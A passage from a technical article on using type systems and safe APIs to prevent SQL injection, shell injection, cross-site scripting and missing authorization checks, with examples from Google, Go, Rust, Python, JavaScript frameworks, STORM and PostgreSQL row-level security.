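The induction shows where the query's text came from, not whether the query is correct. User input can still determine which constants the program joins, so a programmer could rebuild a user's text from one-character constants, though Kern considers such code too obviously wrong for well-meaning developers to write.

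The last part is a wrapper around the database connection:

```go
type SafeDB struct{ db *sql.DB }   // private field

func (s *SafeDB) Query(q TrustedSQLString, args ...any) (*sql.Rows, error) {
    return s.db.Query(q.String(), args...)
}
```

Users' values can now enter only through `args`, which the driver binds as parameters. *safesql* omits two methods of the standard package, `Driver` and `Raw`, that would let an application reach the underlying driver and bypass the check. The guarantee also requires that the build stop application code from importing the standard `database/sql` package, and that no code use two helper packages that convert ordinary strings into trusted ones. Those packages exist for old code not yet converted and for queries stored in a trusted file.

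Some applications can't meet these conditions. A data analysis tool, for example, may be designed to run any SQL that the data's owner enters. For such cases, Google's developers can use a separate package, `unsafequery`, if a security engineer approves. According to Google's book, only a small fraction of queries need it. One engineer, working part-time in rotation, reviews requests from hundreds to thousands of developers to use this package and other restricted functions.

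Java gives every string literal the type `String`, so the Go technique does not work there. Google instead uses Error Prone, a tool that adds checks to the Java compiler. A library author marks a parameter with `@CompileTimeConstant`, and the tool rejects any call whose argument it cannot recognise as constant. Error Prone's *Annotation Interface CompileTimeConstant* lists the accepted arguments, which include a literal, several constants joined together, and a choice between two constants such as `enabled ? "on" : "off"`. A method may also pass on its own parameter if that parameter is `final` and has the same annotation, in which case the tool checks the method's callers.

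The Java check cannot track a constant through a method's return value or most collections. `TrustedSqlString` avoids this limitation because a library needs the check only when it creates a trusted string, and Java's ordinary type checker tracks the string from there. Error Prone also rejects references to methods with parameters that must be constants, because it cannot check the arguments those methods will later receive. A developer can bypass the check with a `@SuppressWarnings` annotation.

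### Google's record

Google began this work in 2013. It changed the query functions for Spanner and F1, the large databases that store data for many of its products, so that the functions no longer accept ordinary strings. In its 2024 overview of its security commitments, Google reported that over the past decade it had seen no SQL injection vulnerabilities in the hundreds of applications involved. Kern wrote in November 2025 that none had been reported for more than a decade.

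Both statements come from Google itself, and neither includes the number of flaws before the change or the number in similar applications that kept the old functions. The claim also covers only known flaws in applications that use the new interfaces. But outside researchers have a reason to look for others, because Google pays them for vulnerabilities.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain this record. In a 2024 interview with the OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, Kern said that a large program might send SQL queries from tens of places. If 300 applications had 30 such places each, an error rate of only 1% across the 9,000 places would produce 90 flaws. Google's reviewers and other tools may deserve some of the credit, but the record is what one would expect if the type works as designed. Kern also said that developers had resisted the change fairly little. He said most did not notice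 it, and those whose code did not work at first could read the documentation and learn how to make a trusted string.

### Python and JavaScript

Python 3.11 added `LiteralString`, a type proposed in the design document PEP 675. If a library declares that its query function takes a `LiteralString`, a type checker accepts literals and combinations of literals, but reports an error if any part is an ordinary string. Functions can return values of this type and lists can hold them, so it serves the purpose of both the Java annotation and `TrustedSqlString`. However, Python ignores type annotations when it runs a program, so `LiteralString` enforces safety only if the team uses a type checker that supports it and blocks code that fails. Even then, values from code without annotations usually have the type `Any`, which the checker lets through.

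Template strings, from PEP 750, arrived in Python 3.14 in October 2025. They look like Python's usual formatted strings, with the prefix `t` instead of `f`:

```python
db.execute(t"SELECT card FROM accounts WHERE type = {card_type}")
```

The `t` prefix produces an object that stores the literal text and the value separately, so a database library can replace the value with a placeholder and bind it. Template strings don't guarantee safety, because a library could still paste the pieces together. A library that accepts only templates prevents accidental concatenation. If the developer types `f` by mistake, Python produces an ordinary string and the library can reject it, though only when the line runs, not when the program compiles. If the library also accepts ordinary strings, the same typo reintroduces the vulnerability.

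JavaScript has had a similar feature, tagged templates, since 2015. When a developer writes a function's name directly before a template, JavaScript passes the function the literal pieces and the values separately. *Safe SQL Template Tag* uses this to return a `SqlFragment` object instead of a string. In its documented example, the library escapes the values and writes them into the SQL text, so safety depends on correct escaping rather than binding. Tagged templates also make safety possible without enforcing it, because a template without the function's name produces an ordinary string, which most database drivers accept. A wrapper that accepted only `SqlFragment` objects would reject that string at runtime.

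### Names, sort orders and filters

A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table or column name, according to the documentation of *Hotcoal*, a Go package for handwritten SQL. The server needs the names to prepare the query. If a developer writes `ORDER BY ?` and binds the text `price`, the database either reports an error or sorts every row by the same word, which leaves the rows in no particular order.

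Developers often respond by pasting the name into the query. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists a safer option, which is to compare the input with a list of permitted values. A trusted string type requires a fixed fragment for each permitted name, as in the earlier example of the sortable table. The same method works for search forms with optional filters:

```go
q := safesql.New("SELECT id FROM items WHERE shop = ?")
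args := []any{shop}
if colour != "" {
    q = safesql.TrustedSQLStringConcat(q, safesql.New(" AND colour = ?"))
    args = append(args, colour)
}
if sort == "price" {
    q = safesql.TrustedSQLStringConcat(q, safesql.New(" ORDER BY price"))
}
rows, err := db.Query(q, args...)
```

The user's choices determine which fragments the program adds, but developers wrote every fragment. For a list of unknown length, as in `WHERE id IN (?, ?, ?)`, the program can join one constant question mark per value.

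This flexibility is an advantage of the type over a simpler check. *SafeSQL*, a separate Go tool with a similar name, requires the query in every call to be a compile-time constant. A form with five optional filters can produce 32 different queries, and a developer using *SafeSQL* would have to write out each one.

The type also stops attacks that pass through the database. An attacker may save harmful text in one part of an application and wait for another part to paste it into a query. Text read from a database is an ordinary string, so the compiler rejects it as a query. The same restriction rules out some legitimate designs. Su and Wassermann mention Bugzilla, a bug-tracking system that stores pieces of users' search queries for later use. With trusted strings, such a system would have to store the chosen fields and values and rebuild the query each time.

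Many developers write little SQL themselves. They use a query builder or an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that presents database rows as objects, and these tools normally bind values automatically. Injection remains possible wherever they accept text. *safe squirrel* gives an example from Squirrel, a query builder for Go, in which a user controls the column name as well as the value. If the user sends `is_superadmin=true OR github` as the column, Squirrel produces this:

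```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE is_superadmin=true OR github = ?
```

Squirrel has bound the value correctly, but the column name has changed the tree. *safe squirrel* prevents this by accepting only constant strings there.

GitHub's *Potentially unsafe quoting* shows a different mistake with the same library. The developer formats JSON into the expression `md5('%s')` and passes the result to Squirrel as raw SQL. JSON does not escape single quotes, so a single quote in the data ends the SQL string early. The developer should have written `md5(?)` and bound the JSON as a value. Most ORMs have similar methods for raw SQL, and a build check that bans only the database's own query function misses them.

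### Shell commands

Programs often run other programs by passing a line of text to a shell, the command interpreter of the operating system. The shell parses the text much as a database parses SQL, and the same kind of mistake is possible:

```python
subprocess.run("resize " + name, shell=True)   # the shell parses the text
subprocess.run(["resize", name])               # no shell is involved
```

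If a user names a file `cat.jpg; rm -r photos`, the first line runs two commands, the second of which deletes the `photos` folder. With the list, Python starts `resize` directly and passes the whole name as one argument. The semicolon has no special meaning, so `resize` looks for a file with that name and presumably fails to find it.

An argument list fixes the boundaries between arguments, but not how the receiving program interprets them. Many programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, so a file named `--output=/etc/passwd` might make `resize` overwrite a system file. Developers can often prevent this by putting `--`, which many programs treat as the end of the options, before the file names. A list also gives no protection if the program is itself a shell, as in `["sh", "-c", command]`.

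Windows adds another problem because it passes a program's arguments as a single line of text, which the program has to split itself. In April 2024, Rust's maintainers fixed a critical vulnerability in the standard library (CVE-2024-24576). The library did not properly escape arguments when starting a Windows batch file, so an attacker who controlled an argument could run other commands.

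## How do auto-escaping templates prevent cross-site scripting?

An auto-escaping template is a web page with gaps for data, and its library encodes the data put into each gap so that the browser treats it as data, not code. This prevents cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an outsider's text runs as script in somebody else's page. For example, if a shop copies a customer's review containing a `<script>` element into a product page unchanged, every visitor's browser runs the attacker's code. That code has the same access as the shop's own, so it can read a visitor's orders or change the delivery address.

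A web server sends the browser a single text with the values already in it, so it cannot use the placeholders that prevent SQL injection. A page can also mix HTML with web addresses, style rules and JavaScript, each of which has its own special characters.

### One value in five places

The most common defence is HTML-escaping, which replaces five characters with codes. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;` and a double quote becomes `&#34;`. The browser displays the original character but doesn't treat it as markup.

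Suppose a site asks users for the address of their home page, and its template puts the answer in five places. Go's templates mark each of these places with `{{.}}`. In the table, `alert(1)` stands for any script an attacker might run.

| Place | Harmful value | Does HTML-escaping stop it? | What the place needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<p>{{.}}</p>` | `<script>alert(1)</script>` | Yes | HTML-escaping |
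| `<p title="{{.}}">` | `" onmouseover="alert(1)` | Yes | HTML-escaping, including quotes |
| `<p title={{.}}>` | `x onmouseover=alert(1)` | No | Codes for spaces and `=` as well |
| `<a href="{{.}}">` | `javascript:alert(1)` | No | A check on the kind of address |
| `<script>var site = {{.}};</script>` | `alert(1)` | No | Conversion to a JavaScript string |

HTML-escaping stops the first two attacks by neutralising the `<` or quote they need. The third attack works without either character because an unquoted attribute value ends at the first space. The text after the space becomes a new attribute containing code that runs when the mouse pointer passes over the paragraph.

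In the fourth case, the value stays inside its attribute, but `javascript:` at the start of an address makes the browser run the rest as code when somebody clicks the link. Encoding individual characters doesn't help, because the problem is the address as a whole. The library has to reject addresses that begin this way.

In the fifth, the value is already a piece of JavaScript. Putting quotes around the gap and HTML-escaping the value doesn't reliably stop users from breaking out of the quotes, because HTML-escaping leaves backslashes unchanged. A value that ends in a backslash cancels the closing quote, and the next value in the script may then run as code. HTML-escaping also corrupts harmless values, because browsers don't decode HTML's codes inside a script block. For example, the name O'Reilly becomes `O&#39;Reilly`.

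Browsers decode HTML entities inside attributes, so HTML-escaping alone isn't enough when the attribute contains code. In `onclick="show('{{.}}')"`, HTML-escaping turns a user's single quote into `&#39;`, but the browser decodes it back to a quote before running the script, and the quote ends the string. The value needs escaping for JavaScript first, then for HTML.

Experienced developers get these rules wrong. In *SCRIPTGARD*, Saxena, Molnar and Livshits examined a released web application, one of the largest studied at the time. Its developers had used sanitizers, functions that encode or filter a value for a particular place in the page, but sometimes chose the wrong one for where the value ended up.

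### How the library chooses an escaper

Contextual auto-escaping makes this choice automatically. Google (2009) described an early version that it had added to two of its template systems, and Go's standard library includes one in a package called `html/template`. The developer writes only the gap. Before any data arrives, the library reads the fixed text of the template as a browser would and keeps track of where it is. Go's *Package template* gives this example:

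```html
<a href="/search?q={{.}}">{{.}}</a>
```

1. The library starts in element text.
2. After `<a href="`, it is at the start of an address, inside a double-quoted attribute.
3. After `/search?q=`, it is in the query part of the address, because it has passed a question mark.
4. At the first gap, it inserts an escaper for query values, followed by one for attributes.
5. After `">`, it is back in element text.
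6. At the second gap, it inserts the HTML escaper.

If a user searches for `cats & dogs`, the link contains `cats%20%26%20dogs` and the visible text contains `cats &amp; dogs`.

In Go's source code (2011), the template library chooses escapers in two stages. It first selects one for the language at that point, such as JavaScript, a style rule or an address, and then adds another for the surrounding quotes or lack of them. Within an address, the treatment depends on where the value appears. After a question mark, the library encodes every character with a special meaning, but in the path it leaves characters such as `/` alone. At the start, it also checks the scheme, the part before the first colon, and accepts only a few, such as `https:`. If the value has any other scheme, the library replaces it with `#ZgotmplZ`, a meaningless word that developers can look up when it appears in a page.

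According to Go's documentation, the browser treats a tag written by the template's author as a tag whatever the data contains, and only code the author wrote runs. The first property is close to Su and Wassermann's definition for SQL, in which each input keeps its own node in the parse tree. Both properties depend on the author being trustworthy, so the package offers no protection if users can edit the templates.

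### Templates with no single answer

Templates can contain conditions and loops, and the position of a gap may then depend on the data:

```html
{{if .HasSite}}<a href="{{else}}<p>{{end}}{{.Name}}
```

`.Name` is the start of a URL if the user has a site and element text otherwise. The library follows both branches from the same starting context and compares the contexts in which they end. Here those contexts differ, so no single escaper is right for `.Name`, and the library returns an error and disables the template.

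For a loop, the library checks that a second pass through the body ends in the same context as the first. This catches a missing quote that would put every second item outside its string. If one template includes another in several contexts, the library analyses a separate copy for each. It also rejects a template that stops halfway through a tag.

Some differences between branches matter only if a gap follows. If one branch writes `/path/` and the other writes `/search?q=`, both end inside an address, but a value needs different encoding after each. The library marks the position as unknown and reports an error only if it reaches a gap there. The developer can fix this by putting a gap inside each branch. The rule rejects some safe templates, such as those where the value is always a number.

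Go performs this analysis when a program first uses a template, not when the program compiles. A team that wants to find rejected templates before release therefore needs a test that renders each one.

### Escaping as a type system

Samuel, Saxena and Song, in *Context-Sensitive Auto-Sanitization in Web Templating Languages Using Type Qualifiers* (2011), turned the method into a type system. They built it into Closure Templates, the system behind Gmail and Google Docs. The type of a string records how it moves the browser from one context to another, written c₁ ↪ c₂. The string `<a href="`, for example, has the type text ↪ start of address. Two rules do most of the work:

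- If e₁ has type c₁ ↪ c₂ and e₂ has type c₂ ↪ c₃, then e₁ followed by e₂ has type c₁ ↪ c₃.
- A template may print a string of type c₁ ↪ c₂ only when its output so far ends in context c₁. The output then ends in c₂.

A user's value starts with the type UNSAFE, which neither rule accepts. The compiler works out which type the value needs at each point and inserts the sanitizer that produces it. If a template passes the type check, every user value in it goes through a sanitizer that matches its context.

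The compiler tracks types through variables because templates often assemble a value before printing it. In the paper's main example, a template builds the address of an image. If the user has a name, the address consists of `/`, the name, `/img?f=` and a link, in that order. Otherwise, it is just the link. Escaping the finished address would also encode the developer's own slashes and question mark and break the image, so the compiler treats the link as a query value in the first case and as a complete address in the second.

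Samuel and colleagues also handle ambiguity differently from Go. Their design accepts an ambiguous template and determines the context at run time. The version they tested instead applied one stricter sanitizer that was safe in every possible context.

They tested the system on 1,035 templates from Google's products after switching off the sanitizers that developers had added by hand. The compiler handled all of them without changes. It made separate copies of 11 templates that other templates used in more than one context, which brought the number of places that print user data to 1,348. Only nine of those places were ambiguous. The compiler chose the same sanitizers as the developers in all but 21 places, where the developers' choice was safe but stricter than necessary.

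HTML-escaping alone would have been adequate in 982 of the 1,348 places, or 72%. A template system that applied only HTML-escaping everywhere would have left the other 366 exposed. Samuel and colleagues say Django, a popular Python framework, worked this way at the time. Google's developers had already protected those 366 places by hand, so they were not vulnerabilities in its products.

In three browsers, compiled templates with auto-escaping took only 3% to 10% longer than templates with no escaping. Working out every context at run time was far slower, raising the total time on a Java server from 431 to 2,972 milliseconds.

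The guarantee holds only if browsers parse the template's fixed text as the compiler does, the sanitizers are correct, and the rest of the program uses the output where the template's author intended. For example, a template's output may be safe as part of a page but unsafe if other code runs it as JavaScript.

### A type for safe HTML

The last assumption can fail, because ordinary code can alter a template's output or build HTML by joining strings. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes Google's solution, which resembles `TrustedSqlString`. Values of a type called `SafeHtml` are safe to send as a page, insert into element text, or assign to `innerHTML`, a browser property that replaces the contents of part of a page. Google changed the functions that send or display HTML so that they accept only `SafeHtml` values, which application code can obtain only from templates and other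 reviewed functions.

Unlike a trusted query, a `SafeHtml` value may contain users' text, as long as a reviewed function has escaped it, so its invariant concerns how the browser will interpret the string rather than who wrote it. The invariant must also hold when a program joins two values. It does if every value begins and ends in element text, because in the notation above, joining two strings of type text ↪ text produces another string of that type. It would fail if `<a href="` counted as safe HTML, because the browser would then read the next string as an address.

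Go's standard package has a similar type, `template.HTML`, which tells the library to insert a string without escaping it. This is useful for formatted text such as `<b>World</b>`. But the type is public, so any code can convert a user's review with `template.HTML(review)`. The compiler accepts this, although the documentation warns against it. A team that wants a guarantee has to add a build check that limits the conversion to reviewed modules.

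### Trusted Types in the browser

JavaScript builds much of a modern page in the browser by changing the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of the page. DOM-based XSS occurs when an attacker's text reaches an injection sink, a function or property that turns strings into code. W3C's *Trusted Types* (2024) counts more than 60 sinks, including `innerHTML`. Searching the source code for them is unreliable, because whether a line such as `foo[bar] = text` uses one depends on what the variables hold when it runs.

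Trusted Types, a browser feature that grew out of Google's proposal to the W3C, the main standards body for the web, puts the check in the sink itself. The site defines a policy, a named function that converts strings into trusted objects:

```js
const policy = trustedTypes.createPolicy("reviews", {
  createHTML: (text) => DOMPurify.sanitize(text)
});

box.innerHTML = policy.createHTML(review);   // accepted
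box.innerHTML = review;                      // TypeError
```

DOMPurify is a widely used library that removes scripts and other dangerous parts from HTML. The last line fails only if the site has turned on enforcement; otherwise, the browser still accepts plain strings. MDN's *Trusted Types API* explains that a site turns on enforcement with `require-trusted-types-for`, an instruction in its Content Security Policy (CSP), the list of restrictions that a site sends to the browser with each page.

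The browser doesn't check what a policy does. A policy that returns its input unchanged would pass the type check but provide no protection, so policies are part of the trusted base and need expert review. The check also happens while the page runs, so a forgotten conversion breaks a feature for users unless tests find it first. The check covers only DOM-based XSS. If the server puts an unescaped review into the page, the browser parses the script without using any of these sinks.

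All the major browser engines now support Trusted Types. Chromium, the basis of Chrome and Edge, has supported it since version 83, and Safari since version 26 (Wang, *Intent to ship*, 2025). Wang also announced that Firefox would enable it in version 148. Firefox was the last to add support, in February 2026 (web.dev, *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest*, 2026). Older browsers ignore the instruction to enforce Trusted Types and accept strings as before.

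### When users may send HTML

Escaping doesn't work when a site lets users format their own text with HTML, because readers would see the tags instead of bold type. Such a site needs a sanitizer that keeps harmless elements and removes the rest. The newer Sanitizer API builds one into the browser. When a developer calls `box.setHTML(review)`, the browser removes anything that could run a script.

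Braun explains in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* why the API's main function, `setHTML`, inserts the HTML directly instead of returning a clean string. A library such as DOMPurify parses the HTML, cleans it and turns it back into text, which the browser parses again. The second parse can produce a different tree because HTML means different things in different parts of a page, and attackers have used such differences to get scripts past sanitizers. With `setHTML`, the browser parses the text once, in the place where it will appear.

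Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the standardised Sanitizer API, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists support in Chrome and Edge from version 146 and none in Safari as of August 2026. The team behind Safari's engine supports the proposal, but a site that uses `setHTML` still needs a library for Safari users.

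### React and Angular

Many developers use a JavaScript framework such as React or Angular instead of Go's templates or Google's internal ones. Both frameworks escape ordinary text by default. In the browser, they usually set attributes through DOM functions instead of writing HTML, so a missing quote can't let a value add a new attribute. They differ from Go's templates, and from each other, in how they handle links and formatted HTML.

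| | Go's `html/template` | React | Angular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in element text | Escapes it | Escapes it | Escapes it |
| `javascript:` link | Replaces it with `#ZgotmplZ` | Blocks it from version 19 | Adds `unsafe:` to the front |
| Formatted HTML | Inserts `template.HTML` unchanged | Inserts it unchanged through `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` | Sanitizes values bound to `innerHTML` |

React allowed `javascript:` links before version 19 (December 2024), although the later of those releases printed a warning during development. An application on an older version is exposed wherever a user can supply a link, even if its developers never use the function for raw HTML. Angular refuses plain strings for addresses that load code into the page, such as the source of an embedded frame. Like Go, it has functions that mark a value as trusted so that it skips the check.

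Neither framework controls code that bypasses it. If a developer fetches an element from the page and assigns to its `innerHTML` directly, the framework's escaping never runs. Trusted Types covers this case because the browser applies the check to every script in the page, whether or not the script uses a framework.

### Google's record on XSS

Around 2014, Google typically found tens of XSS vulnerabilities a year in each large, complex application such as Gmail, according to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*. It has since built escaping templates, safe types and Trusted Types into its web frameworks. In its 2024 overview, Google reported that hundreds of complex applications built on these frameworks had together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. Google Photos, which used the frameworks from the start, had never had an XSS vulnerability discovered in its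 code.

Even if "hundreds" meant only 200 applications, each would average less than one report every 200 years, whereas an application like Gmail once had at least ten in a single year. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because Gmail is larger than most of the others and attracts more attackers. The change in Google's core products may be a fairer measure. Google added the protections to these products' existing code, and their XSS vulnerabilities fell by 90% over the decade but were not eliminated.

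Kern gives a slightly higher figure than Google for recent years, in the "low single digits" across all applications that use the frameworks. He attributes some of the remaining risk to old components that Google has exempted from the type rules until somebody rewrites them. The two sources may also count different sets of applications.

As with SQL injection, the numbers come from Google and include only known flaws. They also don't show how much of the improvement comes from escaping, because Google's applications use CSP to stop browsers from running scripts the site has not approved. If a developer forgets to escape a value and CSP blocks the injected script, the mistake stays in the code, but an outside researcher has no working attack to report.

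## Can types enforce an application's own rules?

Types can enforce many of an application's own rules, but only after someone has stated them. SQL injection is a mistake in any program, so a library designer can exclude it without knowing what the program is for. A rule such as "only the owner may read this invoice" may hold in one application, while another lets accountants read every invoice. As Vatsa, Shome and colleagues point out in *AutoCedar* (2026), a buffer overflow can crash a test program whatever its developers intended, but one user reading another's record is a defect only if it violates a policy that the code never states.

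### Parsing input once

Some rules concern a single piece of input. An order form might require a quantity between 1 and 100, because a negative quantity would turn a purchase into a refund. In the essay *Parse, don’t validate*, Alexis King contrasts two ways to enforce such a rule. A validator checks the input and returns nothing, while a parser checks it and returns a value of a more precise type:

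```rust
mod order {
    pub struct Quantity(u32);   // the number inside is private

    impl Quantity {
        pub fn parse(text: &str) -> Option<Quantity> {
            let n: u32 = text.parse().ok()?;
            if (1..=100).contains(&n) { Some(Quantity(n)) } else { None }
        }
    }
}
```

The function that places an order accepts a `Quantity` instead of a number, and only `parse` can create a `Quantity`. A developer who forgets to check the input has no `Quantity` to pass, so the program does not compile. With a validator, the program compiles even if the developer forgets to call it, because no later code needs its result.

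Sometimes a type's structure is enough to exclude invalid values. King's main example is a list that must not be empty. Haskell's `NonEmpty` type stores the first element separately from the rest, so it cannot represent an empty list.

Parsing all the input at the start also prevents partly completed work. A program that checks its input piece by piece may act on a valid part before reaching an invalid one, and then have to undo what it did.

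This method works for conditions that depend only on the value itself. *Validation and business rules* (2023) gives the example of a restaurant booking. A parser can reject a malformed booking, but whether the restaurant has room depends on its tables, its opening hours and everyone else's bookings. A parser cannot check ownership either, because invoice number 1042 is equally well formed for every user and only the database shows who may open it.

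### A check that code can forget

Many web applications enforce ownership with a check in each handler, the function that answers one kind of request:

```rust
fn show_invoice(db: &Db, user: &Session, id: InvoiceId) -> Result<Page, Error> {
    let invoice = db.fetch(id)?;
    check_owner(user, &invoice)?;   // the program also compiles without this line
    Ok(render(&invoice))
}
```

`Session` identifies the logged-in user, and each question mark ends the function early if that step fails. If a person or a model leaves out the call to `check_owner`, any user can read any invoice by changing the number in the page's address. A test in which a customer opens her own invoice still passes.

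The application may also fetch invoices for a PDF download, a reminder email and a search page, and each of these needs its own check. In Kern's terms, `fetch` is a risky operation whose precondition is that the current user owns the invoice.

### A value that proves the check took place

The alternative is a database interface that returns an invoice only in exchange for evidence of the check. The evidence is a value that no other module can create:

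```rust
mod invoices {
    pub struct CanRead<'s> {
        user: &'s Session,    // private
        invoice: InvoiceId,   // private
    }

    pub fn check_read<'s>(db: &Db, user: &'s Session, id: InvoiceId)
        -> Option<CanRead<'s>>
    {
        if db.owner_of(id)? == user.id() {
            Some(CanRead { user, invoice: id })
        } else {
            None
        }
    }

    pub fn load(db: &Db, proof: &CanRead) -> Result<Invoice, Error> {
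        db.log_access(proof.user.id(), proof.invoice);
        db.fetch(proof.invoice)
    }
}
```

The rest of the application can no longer call `fetch`, so the handler has to obtain a proof first:

```rust
let proof = check_read(db, user, id).ok_or(Error::NotFound)?;
let invoice = load(db, &proof)?;
```

Without the first line, there is no `proof` to pass to `load`, and the compiler rejects the program. The same applies to the PDF download, the reminder email and any handler that a model writes later.

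The proof has to cover a particular record and a particular user. `load` takes the invoice number from the proof, so a handler cannot check invoice 17 and then open invoice 18. The user comes from a `Session`, which only the login code can create. If `check_read` accepted an ordinary user number, a handler could look up the owner's number and pass it in, and the check would always succeed. The lifetime `'s` ties the proof to the session, so the compiler rejects code that keeps a proof after the request ends and uses it for somebody else.

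In Go, any package can declare an empty `CanRead` without calling `check_read`, even though its fields are private, so `load` also has to reject a proof with empty fields.

Here a number stored in the proof links it to the record. *Ghosts of Departed Proofs* (Noonan, 2018) makes the link in the types instead, using a Haskell library that gives values names. In the paper's first example, a function merges two sorted lists, which works only if the program sorted both by the same ordering. The library names the ordering and includes that name in the type of each sorted list. The merge function accepts two lists only if their types contain the same name. The names exist only during compilation, so they add no overhead when the program runs. The same method could tie a permission to one named user and one named invoice.

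A single function that checks ownership and loads the invoice is simpler and often enough. A separate proof is useful when several operations need the same permission or when users can obtain it in several ways. For example, the developer can let accountants read invoices by adding a second function that returns `CanRead`, without changing `load`.

### From a function's contract to a type

Kern derives this pattern from function contracts, which let formal verification tools check one function at a time. If owns(u, i) means that user u owns invoice i, the contracts for the two functions are:

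- `load` requires owns(u, i).
- `check_read` ensures owns(u, i) whenever it succeeds.

The tool first verifies the body of each function against its contract. It then verifies every caller without looking inside the two functions again. In the caller, it replaces the call to `check_read` with an assumption and the call to `load` with an assertion that it has to prove:

```
assume owns(u, i)    // check_read ensures this
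assert owns(u, i)    // load requires this
```

The assertion follows from the assumption, so this caller is correct. A handler that omits the check lacks the first line, so the proof fails.

This works, but the team has to run a prover over the whole program, and every developer has to know how to use it. Kern avoids this by moving the condition into the invariant of a wrapper type, as described earlier. Here the wrapper is `CanRead`, and its invariant is:

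∀ w : CanRead, owns(w.user, w.invoice)

`check_read` creates the values, so it must establish the invariant, which `load` may then rely on. Neither function now needs a written contract, and the ordinary type checker can verify the caller.

Ownership complicates this argument because it can change. A type invariant has to hold for as long as the value exists, but another request might transfer the invoice just after the check. The module can therefore guarantee only that the user owned the invoice at some moment during the request. This is usually acceptable for displaying an invoice. For an operation such as moving money, the module should check ownership and perform the operation in one database transaction that locks the record.

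### Typestate

Other rules concern the order of events, such as a rule that a manager must approve a refund before the company pays it. Typestate, which Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini introduced in 1986, makes the object's current stage part of its type:

```rust
pub struct Refund<Stage> { id: RefundId, amount: Money, stage: Stage }   // private fields

impl Refund<Requested> {
    pub fn approve(self, by: &Manager) -> Refund<Approved> { /* ... */ }
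}

impl Refund<Approved> {
    pub fn pay(self) -> Receipt { /* ... */ }
}
```

A `Refund<Requested>` has no `pay` method, so code that calls `pay` on an unapproved refund does not compile. The `approve` and `pay` methods take ownership of the refund, so the old variable cannot be used after either call, and the same object cannot be paid twice. Java and Go have no ownership rules, so code in those languages could keep the old object and call its methods twice.

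The compiler tracks only objects inside one running program. If the manager approves the refund on Monday and the company pays it on Friday, the database stores its stage in between. The loading function has to read that stage and return the matching type. Two requests could also load the same approved refund at the same moment and both pay it. To prevent this, the database must change the stage from approved to paid in a single step that only one request can complete.

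### Refinement types

A refinement type attaches a logical condition to an ordinary type. For example, {v : Int | 0 ≤ v} is the type of non-negative integers. The checker turns the program into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, which automatically decides whether they are true. The checker can often prove from the surrounding code that a value meets the condition, so the developer doesn't need a wrapper with a private constructor.

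Bengtson, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Refinement Types for Secure Implementations*, applied the method to cryptographic protocols and access control. Lehmann, Kunkel and colleagues (2021), in *STORM*, built it into a web framework for Haskell. In STORM, developers write the access rules beside the description of the database tables. The invoice rule would look roughly like this:

```
Invoice
  owner   UserId
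  amount  Int
  read [amount] @IsOwner

def IsOwner(row: Invoice, user: User):
  row.owner == user.id
```

A handler that lists a user's invoices contains no explicit check:

```haskell
showInvoices = do
  viewer   <- authUser                      -- the logged-in user
  invoices <- select (Owner ==. viewer)
  amounts  <- mapM (project Amount) invoices
  respond (show amounts)                    -- send to the logged-in user
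```

STORM's types keep track of three conditions. The first, inv(r), is what the query guarantees about each row r that it returns. The second, auth(u), describes the users u who may receive the result, and the third, pol(r, u), is the developer's rule. The checker has to prove that, for every row and every user,

inv(r) ∧ auth(u) ⇒ pol(r, u)

In this handler, the query guarantees that r.owner = viewer. Only the viewer receives the result, so u = viewer and therefore r.owner = u, which is the rule. If the developer selects all invoices instead, the query guarantees nothing about the owner. The formula is then false for any invoice that belongs to someone else, and the program does not compile. STORM also tracks where the data goes after the query.

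Lehmann and colleagues proved that a well-typed program cannot leak or corrupt protected data in λSTORM, a simplified version of their framework in which every table has exactly two columns and all values have the same type. The full framework, which uses an ordinary SQL database, has no such proof.

In three sample applications, developers had to write one line of type annotation for every 19 lines of code, or one for every 29 excluding trivial annotations. The checker verifies these annotations, so a wrong one causes an error rather than a security hole. Checking a whole application took between 20 seconds and two minutes on a laptop, but checking a single handler typically took a few seconds.

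The team also built and deployed two applications, a tool for programming classes and a video meeting site. Together they contain about 7,400 lines of code, of which 69 state the access rules. A reviewer has to read only those 69 lines to learn who can see what. On the meeting site, the checker found a conflict between two rules that each looked reasonable. Users could hide which room they were in, but only people inside a room could change its topic, so a change of topic could reveal a hidden user's location.

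STORM cannot express rules that depend on the absence of a record. In a conference system, for example, a reviewer may read a paper unless the database lists a conflict of interest between them, so the developers had to represent conflicts differently. STORM handles changing permissions much as `CanRead` does. If a user withdraws access while a handler is running, that handler may still finish, but the next one has to query the database again.

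### Row-level security

Some databases can enforce the rule themselves. In PostgreSQL, this feature is called row-level security:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY owner_only ON invoices
  USING (owner_id = current_setting('app.user_id')::int);
```

At the start of each transaction, the application sets `app.user_id` to the logged-in user's number. PostgreSQL then applies the condition to every query on the table, as if the developer had added it to the `WHERE` clause. The faulty handler from earlier would still compile, but the database would return no rows when a user asked for somebody else's invoice.

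This protection covers programs in any language, including reports in handwritten SQL. But PostgreSQL does not apply the policy to administrators or, by default, to the table's owner, so an application that connects as either has no protection. The code that sets the user is also part of the trusted base. Applications normally reuse database connections, and if one request leaves its user number in place, the next request may see the wrong person's invoices. An attacker who can inject SQL can also change the setting, so the application still needs parameterized queries.

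| Approach | If a developer forgets the check | What it covers | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check in each handler | Any user can read the invoice | That handler | Every handler |
| Proof value | The program does not compile | Code that has no other access to the database | The module that creates proofs |
| STORM | The program does not compile | Haskell code written with the framework | The rules, the framework and the checker |
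| Row-level security | The database returns no row | All queries from restricted accounts | The rules, the database and the code that sets the user |

Row-level security applies only inside the database, so it can't control who opens a PDF copy of the invoice on a file server. A function that opens the file can require a `CanRead` value, just as `load` does. A team can use both methods, so that the compiler reports the mistake to the developer and the database limits the damage if the compiler misses something.

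### Models that write code against the types

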